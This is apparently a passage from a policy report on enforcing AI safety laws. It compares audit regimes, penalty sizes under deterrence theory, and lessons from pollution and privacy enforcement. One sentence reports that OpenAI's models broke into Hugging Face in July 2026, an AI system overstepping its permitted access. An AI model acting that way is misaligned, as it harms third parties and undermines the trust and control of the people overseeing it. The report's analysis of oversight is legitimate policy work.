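A federal proposal would let auditors judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to license independent verification organizations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a large developer would have a licensed organization review it every six months. The organization would check the developer's compliance and assess whether its safety framework, governance and precautions were adequate, with access to staff and unredacted documents.

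The Center would receive the results, discipline poor auditors and refer cases to the federal attorney general. The draft allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost up to $30 million, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted it as a single violation. A developer that admitted to barely testing its models could pass the Illinois audit, but it should get a bad report under this scheme.

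To judge adequacy, someone has to decide what adequate means, and in 2024 Anthropic did not want to give officials that power. The company has since changed its mind. In a June 2026 essay that the committee quoted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to move beyond transparency to binding regulation, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

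Anthropic can afford such tests more easily than a smaller rival can, so it has a commercial interest in supporting them. But it was also one of the best-informed critics of early intervention, and it now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify intervening. This change of position weakens the case for waiting more than another statement from a long-standing advocate of regulation would.

The table compares the four audit schemes.

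| | Ball's framework | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois, SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer be audited? | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | Yes |
| How often? | Yearly | No set interval | Yearly | Every six months |
| What does the auditor check? | The private body's own standards | Risks of a model, or controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the act | Compliance and the adequacy of precautions |
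| What can follow a bad result? | Loss of protection from misuse suits | No penalty under either act | Attorney general may seek a penalty | Referral to the federal attorney general |

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union relies more directly on a public regulator. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models made available in the EU and sets stricter duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

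Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Commission can ask a developer for documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by alerting the AI Office to a danger.

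The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties. It can ask for extra precautions if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concerns about a systemic risk. At the extreme, it can have the developer restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission makes any of these demands, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead.

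The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, with $800 million in yearly revenue, the maximum would be $24 million. The Commission doesn't have to go to court first, though the developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Fines apply to intentional or negligent violations of the act, and to refusing access or giving misleading answers. A company that obstructs investigators therefore risks as large a fine as one that admits a violation, which removes much of the benefit of hiding evidence.

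These powers have gaps too. They apply to models on the EU market, so they would probably not cover an agent that Larkfield used only internally, although such an agent can be as dangerous as one on sale. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission also has to find and keep specialists whom the companies would like to hire. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar point about an earlier version of SB 813, arguing that the bill's seven-member commission could not possibly know enough to set standards for every use of AI. The EU can bring in outside experts for a particular evaluation, which helps with the shortage but again raises the question of whether those experts are independent.

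### The enforcement pyramid

The EU's sequence of dialogue, requests, orders and fines resembles the well-known enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite. Persuasion is at the broad base because regulators should use it most. The higher levels are, in order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension and license revocation. A regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the company resists and comes back down if it cooperates.

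Ayres and Braithwaite started from the fact that companies break rules for different reasons. Some make honest mistakes or don't understand what the law requires, and punishing them at once wastes money and may make them hostile and secretive. Others calculate that breaking the rules is profitable, and they will exploit a regulator that only ever persuades. A regulator often can't tell which kind of company it is dealing with, so it tries cooperation first and judges the company by its response. Companies have reason to take even a friendly conversation seriously because the regulator can escalate to severe sanctions.

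A well-run pyramid rarely needs the severe sanctions at its top, but only because the milder steps below them work. An authority whose only sanction is drastic will hesitate to use it against ordinary violations. Companies know this, so they can ignore the authority until they do something terrible. The pyramid therefore does not support narrow enforcement.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Larkfield saves $2 million a year by skipping its log reviews. Suppose that the state can only shut the company down, at a cost to Larkfield of $500 million, and that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of its doing so over unread logs. The expected cost of skipping the reviews is $500,000, so Larkfield skips them:

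$500 million × 1/1,000 = $500,000

Now suppose that a regulator finds the lapse and sends a letter asking Larkfield to resume the reviews. If Larkfield refuses, there is a 60% chance of a $5 million penalty:

$5 million × 60% = $3 million

Refusing would now cost Larkfield more than the reviews, so it resumes them when the letter arrives, and the state never has to collect the penalty. The maximum penalty is far smaller under the second system, but the logs get read because the company believes the regulator will impose a penalty.

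In an emergency, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, the regulator should skip persuasion and go straight to an order or a court. Under responsive regulation, the regulator must also see enough of a company's conduct to know when to escalate to tougher measures, which is why supporters of the approach value audits and information requests.

Repeated private conversations between officials and the same few companies can also lead to regulatory capture. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the same right to sue. None of the AI audit schemes goes that far. Illinois gives the public only a summary of each audit, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the attorney general was being patient or had given up, and they have no right to enforce the act themselves.

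Ayres and Braithwaite also described "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and breaking them is against the law. SB 53 comes close to this, except that no official approves a developer's safety framework first. California also lacks a formal step between informal pressure and a lawsuit for money. A power to order companies to keep their published promises would provide that step without requiring officials to decide what the promises should be.

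## How large a penalty must be to deter

In the last example, Larkfield resumed its log reviews because the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, came to more than the reviews cost. The economist Gary Becker (1974) gave this reasoning its modern form in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money in other ways. He meant this to cover burglary as well as white-collar offenses such as tax evasion, though it probably describes companies with finance departments more accurately than burglars.

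### The deterrence condition

In its simplest form, a penalty deters a violation when

p × f > g

- p is the probability of punishment, meaning the chance that the state discovers the violation, takes action and wins.
- f is the penalty that the company then pays.
- g is the company's gain from the violation. The gain can be money saved by leaving out a precaution, as Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out.

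A company that breaks the rule gains g and pays f with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by g − p × f. Once that amount falls below zero, obeying is cheaper. Dividing both sides of the condition by p gives the penalty that the law needs:

f > g ÷ p

Suppose a developer can release a model early by skipping a safety step, which earns it $50 million, and that it has a one-in-five chance of punishment:

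$50 million ÷ 0.2 = $250 million

Suppose a developer gains $50 million by skipping a safety step and has a 20% chance of being caught. The penalty must exceed $250 million to deter it. If the penalty were $100 million, the developer would expect to pay $20 million on average and would still be $30 million better off. The gain and the chance of being caught are illustrative, since no public record shows what a skipped step is worth or how often a state would catch it.

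This calculation assumes that a one-in-five chance of losing $250 million deters a company as much as a certain loss of $50 million. A smaller penalty would be enough for a company that dislikes risk, while one that likes risk would need a larger penalty. Becker noted that criminals seemed to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in his model means that they like risk. If the people who run AI companies are similar, frequent investigations would deter them better than a very large maximum penalty.

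The gain can also be much larger than the money saved. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that a developer required by law to disclose its training data may rationally stay silent, because disclosure could expose it to more serious liability under copyright or privacy law. For such a developer, g includes the lawsuits it avoids by staying silent.

### What each law could charge

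OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. The table below uses four times that figure, $40 billion, as annual turnover. The 90-day violation and the $1 billion training run are invented. Each row shows the maximum penalty for a violation that gains the company $50 million.

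| Law or proposal | Maximum penalty | Average cost at a one-in-five chance | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | $1 million | $200,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Great American AI Act draft: $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | $18 million | More than about 56% |
| SB 1047: 10% of a $1 billion training run | $100 million | $20 million | More than 50% |
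| EU AI Act: 3% of $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | $240 million | More than about 4% |

Only the EU penalty exceeds the required $250 million. SB 1047's 30% rate for later violations would also have exceeded it, at $300 million, but the final bill limited these penalties to violations that caused harm or threatened it imminently. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in revenue equal to SB 53's maximum penalty in about 13 minutes.

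SB 53's penalty can still deter violations that save a company little money. If the chance of punishment is one in five, a $1 million penalty is enough to deter any violation worth less than $200,000 to the company. Posting a finished report on a website costs far less than that, so a rational company should post it. The penalty is therefore much better suited to enforcing paperwork requirements than expensive precautions, although SB 53 applies it to both.

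The federal draft's penalty of $1 million a day would increase the total for long violations, but it might replace state penalties such as California's rather than add to them. The draft would suspend for three years states' power to regulate how AI systems are built, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

These comparisons make every law look like a stronger deterrent than it is, because courts can impose less than the maximum and many cases settle. A company settles when it expects to do better than at trial, so settlements weaken deterrence unless the state raises penalties to compensate, as Polinsky and Shavell (1998) observe in *Public Enforcement of Law*.

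A state can in principle save money on investigators by raising the penalty. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection deters as well as a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance, since both cost the offender $1,000 on average. California can't do this with a low ceiling on penalties. It would have to make up for small fines with a high chance of detection, and even certain detection would not deter a violation that gains the offender $50 million.

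### When the penalty depends on harm

Narrow enforcement adds another condition, since the state can collect only if the violation causes grave harm or an imminent threat of it. Let q be the chance that this happens. The company now pays only if the harm or threat occurs and punishment follows, so the penalty must satisfy

f > g ÷ (p × q)

For the same $50 million gain, the required penalty grows as harm becomes less likely:

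| Chance that the violation triggers enforcement (q) | Penalty needed if punishment then has a one-in-five chance | Penalty needed if punishment is then certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
| 1 in 100 | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $250 billion | $50 billion |

The right-hand column better fits a disaster that everybody can trace to its source. Investigators, journalists and victims would all look for the cause, whereas a skipped test that hurt no one might go unnoticed. But in the example, that scrutiny can raise the chance of punishment at most fivefold, from 20% to 100%. When the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, the penalty would still have to be $50 billion even if punishment were certain, 200 times what the state would need if it could act on the skipped step itself.

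Polinsky and Shavell give a smaller example. A company stores chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10% chance of bursting and causing $10 million of damage. The state can make the company expect to pay $10 million if the tank bursts, or $1 million for using the tank. Both penalties give the company the same reason to replace the tank if it can pay them, but it may not have $10 million.

They also give reasons why it is sometimes better to wait until harm occurs. Measuring the damage from a spill is easier than estimating the expected damage from a bad tank, and the police can catch a driver who crashes more easily than one who speeds. Expected harm is certainly hard to estimate for AI. Even when a developer has plainly skipped a promised test, a court needs some idea of the danger to choose between a $1 million penalty and a $250 million one.

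### The judgment-proof problem

No penalty can take more than a company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. If w is everything a developer could lose, raising f above w adds nothing to deterrence, so a harm-based penalty can work only if

p × q × w > g

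Anthropic held total assets of $147.4 billion on 30 June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). That figure overstates what it could pay, because other creditors also have claims on those assets. A company's market value may better measure what its owners stand to lose. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but a disaster would probably destroy much of that value before any court could collect it.

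The next table gives the rarest harm for which even a ruinous penalty could deter a $50 million gain.

| What the developer could lose (w) | If punishment has a one-in-five chance | If punishment is certain |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (an invented small developer) | 1 in 8 | 1 in 40 |
| $147.4 billion (Anthropic's total assets) | About 1 in 590 | About 1 in 2,950 |
| $1.25 trillion (OpenAI's valuation) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

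If skipping the step created a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster and punishment afterward were certain, the penalty would still have to exceed $5 trillion, which is more than any AI company could pay.

Shavell found that a company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause takes too little care, and may also take up an activity that it should have left alone. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The lack of care is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. The standard of reasonable care in SB 1047 would therefore have given a developer with few assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability with the same penalties.

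The insurance Weil wants has to be compulsory to help here, because companies with few assets have little reason to buy it, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. A legal requirement solves that problem, but when insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, cover removes part of the customers' reason to be careful. For example, an insurer can check that a developer owns monitoring software much more easily than it can check that engineers read the results.

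*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) favors government insurance with risk-based premiums for disasters that no private insurer could cover. It argues that accurate premiums would give developers clearer guidance on what to fix than the punitive damages Weil proposes, with less litigation. It also concedes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks.

A civil penalty for the skipped step avoids much of this. To deter the developer in the example, the penalty must be a little over $250 million, which the largest companies could pay several times over. This is probably the hardest argument against narrow enforcement to answer on economic grounds.

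### Reputation, investors and court orders

A company that breaks the law may lose more than the penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the loss of reputation, L, to the fine, so that the condition becomes

p × (f + L) > g

In its illustrative example, a company in India can save 100 million rupees a year by neglecting data protection, but this carries a 15% chance of both a 2.5 billion rupee fine and a 1 billion rupee reputational loss. The expected cost of 525 million rupees is more than five times the saving, and the company would comply even if the chance were only 3%. With fines that large, the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

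The formula makes SB 53's $1 million penalty look less inadequate. The developer that gains $50 million by violating the law would comply if punishment also cost it more than $249 million in lost business or market value. That is about 0.6% of $40 billion in annual revenue, or 0.02% of a $1.25 trillion valuation. One large contract canceled by a bank or government agency could account for much of that loss.

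It is less clear that customers and investors would react this way. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet OpenAI's revenue for July to September was nearly 50% higher than in the previous quarter. Revenue might have grown even faster without the incident, so reputation may still matter, but the growth suggests that a court judgment over an unread log would be unlikely to do $249 million of damage.

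Customers may also push AI developers for safety even without fines. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which businesses that build products on an AI system bear some of the losses when it fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. That pressure should be much weaker when the victims have no dealings with either the developer or the business.

An injunction ordering a developer to carry out the skipped step ends the gain but leaves the developer with whatever it earned before the order. If half of the $50 million had already come in, a developer facing only this order would still profit from breaking the rule. An order to withdraw products from sale is far more severe. For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, three days without sales would cost about $330 million in revenue, though somewhat less in profit. SB 53's enforcement clause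 provides for neither kind of order.

The total would also rise if a judge counted each missed day separately, as one might with Larkfield's 21 reviews. At $1 million each, more than 250 violations would exceed the required penalty, so a developer that broke a daily promise for a year might face $365 million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. That uncertainty alone might lead a cautious board to comply.

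### Penalties that are too large

The smallest penalty that will make a company follow a rule is g ÷ p, the company's gain from breaking the rule divided by the probability of detection. This holds whether or not the rule is worth following. Economists more often base the penalty on the harm caused by the violation. Under strict liability, Polinsky and Shavell's ideal fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that a company breaks the rule only when it gains more than others lose.

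Suppose the safety step that costs the developer $50 million would prevent only $10 million of expected harm. The formula gives a fine of $50 million ($10 million ÷ 0.2). The developer would skip the step and expect to pay $10 million, and society would be $40 million better off than if the developer had complied. A fine at the EU's $1.2 billion maximum would over-deter the developer, leading it to spend $50 million to prevent $10 million of harm. The best remedy is usually to drop a rule that costs more than the harm it prevents.

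If the step would prevent $500 million of expected harm, the same formula gives a $2.5 billion fine, although any fine over $250 million would secure compliance. *Deterrence and Damages* argues more generally that multiplying the harm in this way is almost never necessary, because smaller penalties can often deter just as well. A legislature that has already decided which steps are worthwhile therefore doesn't need to threaten the largest fine the theory permits.

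Legal mistakes cause over-deterrence even when the rule is good. Let a be the chance that a court wrongly clears a guilty company, and b the chance that it wrongly punishes an innocent one. If p now means the chance that the state brings a case, Polinsky and Shavell's analysis gives

f > g ÷ [p × (1 − a − b)]

Both errors weaken deterrence, because each narrows the difference between how the law treats the guilty and the innocent. If each is 10%, the required penalty in the example rises from $250 million to $312.5 million. A developer that had done every test would then face an average loss of $6.25 million from wrongful punishment:

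0.2 × 0.1 × $312.5 million = $6.25 million

If penalties are too large, a developer might spend money on needless documents and duplicate tests to protect itself. Smaller developers might leave the field, since a single mistaken judgment could ruin them. These risks support part of Anthropic's 2024 argument for waiting, because officials will make more errors while the science is unsettled. The argument is weaker when a developer has broken a plain promise.

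Large payments do not necessarily cripple a leading developer. Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 included a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which equaled about a third of its revenue that year. In the next six months, the company took in $16.3 billion.

If the penalty ceiling is too low, a developer that has broken the law once has little reason not to break it again. Under SB 53, lying about having skipped the $50 million step adds at most another $1 million in penalties. Penalties that rise steeply with the seriousness of the conduct would discourage the second offense, as the tiered scale in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 tried to do.

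### Changing the assumed numbers

The result for SB 53 hardly depends on the assumptions. A single $1 million penalty cannot by itself deter a violation worth more than $1 million, however likely the state is to catch it. The penalty's size relative to revenue changes only slightly with better figures. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion as of September, which would shorten the time OpenAI takes to earn $1 million from 13 minutes to about ten and a half.

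The penalties in the federal draft and SB 1047 could be large enough to deter or too small, depending on the case. If skipping the step gained $15 million instead of $50 million, the required penalty would be $75 million, and both would exceed it. They would also be large enough for a gain of $50 million if the violation lasted 300 days or the training run cost $3 billion.

The EU fine would still deter if the company's turnover were only $20 billion, because the maximum would be $600 million. Its deterrent effect is much more sensitive to the chance of punishment. If that chance fell from one in five to one in fifty, the required penalty would rise to $2.5 billion, more than twice the $1.2 billion maximum on a turnover of $40 billion.

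Suppose a violation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. A rule that applies only after the disaster needs a larger penalty than one that applies to the violation itself, if the state would punish more than 1 in 1,000 violations without waiting for harm. How much larger depends on how often the state would catch violations. The developer's gain, its revenue and the size of the disaster don't affect this comparison.

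## What environmental and privacy enforcement has shown

Those calculations used invented chances of punishment. Pollution and privacy law provide real figures, because officials in both fields have spent years inspecting, fining and suing ordinary companies. No study here tests narrow enforcement itself, because the environmental agencies involved could act before grave harm occurred. But agencies with more offenders than staff have always had to choose whom to pursue, and economists have measured how well this selective enforcement works and what its success depends on.

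### Choosing which plants to inspect

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits but more polluting plants than its inspectors can cover. Its regulator can close a plant, cut off its utilities or make it install equipment, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL of an experiment there. Inspectors had considerable freedom to decide which plants to visit. That freedom might help them catch the worst polluters, or let them leave some plants alone for reasons unrelated to pollution.

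Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the regulator to measure the value of the inspectors' choices. They randomly selected 481 of 960 plants for extra inspections. Each got at least one visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three, or about three visits a year. The researchers also assigned the extra visits at random, so that inspectors couldn't choose where they went. The 481 plants received more than twice as many inspections as the other 479.

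The extra visits raised compliance only slightly. According to a 2014 version of the paper, inspectors cited the 481 plants more than twice as often as the others, but were no more likely to find a plant emitting at least five times the legal limit or to impose a costly penalty. The extra visits seem mostly to have turned up small violations that the regulator did not intend to punish.

The researchers then used the results to model how the regulator chose its targets, and estimated that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. This is the best evidence for concentrating on extreme cases. An agency forced to treat every plant alike would have wasted most of its effort on nearly clean plants.

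The factor of three comes from the model, though, since the experiment did not directly compare inspections the regulator chose with an equal number of random ones. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator, despite targeting well, had poor information about which plants were dirty, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

In January 2015, Gujarat's regulator tried to improve some of that information by adopting the main safeguards from the same researchers' experiment with pollution auditors, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. The regulator can therefore choose its own targets while relying on reports from auditors not picked by the plants.

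The experiment only partly supports narrow enforcement. It suggests that officials should be free to pursue the worst offenders and ignore trivial ones. But the inspectors in Gujarat found those offenders by visiting plants that were still operating, without waiting for proof of grave harm.

### How far one fine reaches

A fine can also influence companies that the state never inspects, if they hear about it. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measured this effect among 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States. Between 1988 and 1996, these mills broke their limits on two common water pollutants 423 times. Officials responded with 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations.

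Each fine nevertheless reduced the chance of a violation across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this effect came from the regulator's reputation. Mills that had only seen a neighbor fined improved almost as much as the mill that paid. In the second year, the chance of a violation at the state's other mills was still about 27% lower.

The fines averaged $48,000, less than a twentieth of SB 53's maximum, and the smallest was $500. Spread over all 423 violations, they came to about $2,700 each. A 10% larger fine reduced the chance of a violation by only about 1% more, so whether the state fined anyone mattered much more than the size of the fine. Shimshack and Ward suggest that mills may also have feared bad publicity, worse relations with the regulator and heavier fines next time.

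This gives some support to the view that a $1 million penalty could matter to an AI developer. But a mill probably saves far less by exceeding its limit for a month than a developer saves by skipping an expensive safety step. The study also covered only fines for pollution and excluded those for paperwork or reporting errors, so it gives little reason to conclude that fining one developer for a late report would make others test their models more carefully.

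Formal steps short of a fine did not work as well. Officials took 44 of them, such as notices of noncompliance and administrative orders, and the researchers could detect no effect on compliance. This poses a problem for the enforcement pyramid, which relies on mild measures most of the time. Its defenders can reply that a warning works only when companies expect a penalty to follow, and that few of these mills had much reason to expect one, since only 8 of the 23 authorities in the study imposed any fine.

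The two-thirds figure is less certain than an experimental result because states weren't chosen at random to impose fines. A state that fined a mill may have become stricter in other ways that year, or violations might have fallen anyway after an unusually bad period. The researchers adjusted for differences between states, years and mills. A plain comparison of years with and without a recent fine gave a similar drop of 62%, but 24 fines is still a small number to base an estimate on.

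Regulators combined these few fines with extensive routine monitoring. Every mill had to report its emissions each month, and regulators visited each mill about 1.1 times a year, largely to check that the reports were accurate. Officials could therefore learn of a violation without waiting for an inspection or visible damage to a river. An employee who deliberately falsified a report could go to jail, whereas SB 53 punishes a false statement with a civil penalty on the company.

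An additional inspection did less than an additional fine, and its effect faded within a year. But the study could only measure the effect of a few more or fewer inspections in a system that already had them, so it is weak evidence for spending money on lawyers instead of standing supervision. Shimshack and Ward point out that any enforcement system needs some way to verify emissions.

### Lighter penalties for a first offense

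A large Texas oil refinery shows how the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats repeat offenders. In 2011, after some minor violations, workers at the refinery closed a valve they should have left open. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other chemicals. The EPA then classed the refinery as a "high priority violator." When the refinery had another small, similar release in 2012, the EPA doubled its fine. The refinery made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment, and lost the label in 2013.

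The example comes from *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018), a working paper on enforcement of the federal Clean Air Act. Its data cover 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013, of which 88.4% were never out of compliance. The table shows how enforcement increased for the rest.

| Plant's status | Chance of an inspection in a quarter | Chance of a fine in a quarter | Average fine per quarter, including plants that paid nothing |
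|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.15% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | 2.75% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | 11.9% | $8,050 |

Some of the increase in fines reflects worse violations, so the table does not by itself show that escalation works. The economists therefore estimated how much of a burden inspections, fines and the high priority label were for plants, and simulated other policies. For the average plant, the label alone was as much of a burden as a $10,900 fine every quarter.

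*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) simulated equal fines for regular and high priority violators. It found that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that the EPA would have to raise fines by 519% to keep the damage constant. In the working paper's simulation with total fines unchanged, nearly 23 times as many plants became high priority violators, and officials had to carry out 120% more inspections.

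In another simulation, every plant paid the full cost of its pollution, as some economists recommend. The average fine rose from about $300 per quarter to almost $55,000, while pollution damage fell by only 13%. The EPA gets most of the benefit with much smaller fines because plants know that repeated violations will cost them more. It deliberately under-punishes a first violation to strengthen the deterrent against the next one.

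The EPA saves its heaviest penalties for the worst offenders, and this policy appears to work well, which gives some support to narrow enforcement. But the policy depends on officials recording a plant's earlier violations. Each quarter, officials inspect about one in twelve plants with no violation on record, and an ordinary violation nearly triples a plant's chance of inspection. If the law ignored every violation until it caused grave harm, regulators would have no record of earlier offenses to justify heavier penalties for repeat offenders.

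Under the EPA's criteria, a plant can also become a high priority violator if it substantially fails to test, monitor, keep records or report. An agency using the same approach for AI could leave a late report unpunished but act firmly against a developer that had stopped recording what its models did.

SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for first and later violations, so a court can punish a repeat violation more harshly only if it fined the first one below the maximum. New York and Illinois set higher maximums for later violations, which gives courts more room to increase the penalty. In the EPA's data, the average fine was 13 times higher for high priority violators than for regular ones. However, the simulations suggest that making the EPA's scale even steeper would have achieved little, so the increase need not be as large as possible.

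All these results depend on a model that assumes plants correctly predict how the regulator will treat them. Most of the observations also lacked detailed pollution data. The study is good evidence for escalating fines, but it doesn't show what would happen if the routine inspections stopped, because the economists could not simulate different inspection policies.

### Illinois and the price of a fingerprint

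Privacy law gives a better test of private lawsuits. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to obtain written consent before it collects someone's fingerprints or face measurements, and lets that person sue if the company fails to do so. A successful claimant receives actual damages or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or willful one, according to a case note on JD Supra, a legal news site.

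In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her teenage son's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation was the injury, so she did not have to plead actual damages, as summarized in Midpage's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023). Without that rule, almost nobody could have enforced the act, because people rarely lose money when a company scans a finger without the right form. They may still suffer badly if criminals later steal the scan, since they can't change their fingerprints.

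The next dispute was over how to count violations. White Castle, a hamburger chain, made employees scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use its computers. It introduced the system in about 2004, before the act existed, according to Hunton's *Illinois Supreme Court Rules That a Claim Under BIPA Accrues*. Latrina Cothron, a manager, sued on behalf of the company's Illinois employees. White Castle argued that each employee had at most one claim, which arose at the first scan.

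On 17 February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that every scan created a new claim. White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*. Jaworski and Herman's *Each Scan an Accrual* explains that the majority acknowledged the estimate but said the statute's text required the result.

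The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an employee scanned a finger twice a shift for 250 shifts a year. Claims can go back five years, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Illinois Supreme Court Holds That Every Unlawful Biometric Scan or Transmission*. At the lower rate, that one employee could claim:

2 × 250 × 5 × $1,000 = $2.5 million

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged the court to reject this way of counting. Even well-known law firms that represent claimants had publicly supported White Castle's position, according to McDermott Will & Emery. Trial judges kept discretion over how much to award, as Inside Class Actions reported, but a company deciding whether to settle could hardly rely on a judge to reduce billions of dollars to a reasonable amount.

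Illinois amended the act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and the person can recover only once. The employee in the example would get $1,000 instead of $2.5 million. If all 9,500 employees won $1,000 each, White Castle would owe $9.5 million, which is still enough to make a company fix its consent forms.

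SB 53 leaves the same question open, which is why Larkfield's maximum penalty for its unread logs was uncertain. In a worse case, a developer promises in its safety framework to screen every request for signs of weapons research, but the screening fails for an hour while users send a million requests. Counting each request as a violation would give a maximum penalty of $1 trillion. A judge is unlikely to impose that because SB 53 ties the penalty to severity, but the legislature could easily have written a counting rule.

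The Illinois experience offers one important argument for private suits, which is that people enforced a law against conduct that had not yet caused measurable harm, without needing an official's permission. It also gives developers good reason to fear such suits, because when the law fixes a sum unrelated to the claimant's loss, the damages for a small drafting mistake can be multiplied by every employee and every working day.

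### California's 30 days to cure

California took the opposite approach with its Consumer Privacy Act, which gives people rights such as the right to stop a company from selling their personal data. The attorney general began enforcing it in July 2020. Individuals could sue only over certain data breaches. For other violations, the attorney general could seek up to $2,500 each, or $7,500 if they were intentional, but only if the company failed to fix the problem within 30 days of being notified.

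In July 2021, Attorney General Rob Bonta reported that 75% of the companies that received the notices had complied within 30 days. The others were still within their 30 days or under investigation. A letter was a cheap and quick way to fix a missing link or an unclear privacy notice.

The figure covers only companies that received a letter, not the many others that might have been waiting for one. A company saves money by delaying compliance if it knows it can always fix a violation after the state notices. Because the guaranteed cure reduces the expected penalty for a first discovery to zero, even frequent investigations don't deter the delay.

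Bonta's predecessor, Xavier Becerra, had made much the same complaint before enforcement began. In 2019 he backed an unsuccessful bill to abolish the cure period, which he regarded as a free pass. Voters approved Proposition 24 in November 2020. It ended the guaranteed cure period from January 2023 and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which can impose fines after its own hearing. The agency may still give a company time to fix a problem, but it doesn't have to. It may consider whether the company meant to break the law and whether it tried to fix the problem before the agency contacted it.

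The attorney general reached only three public settlements under the act in the first four and a half years, for about $2.1 million altogether. The first was with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in August 2022, for $1.2 million. According to the state, Sephora had sold customers' data without telling them, ignored their requests to opt out and failed to cure the violations in time. Settlements with the delivery company DoorDash and the game maker Tilting Point followed in 2024, for $375,000 and $500,000.

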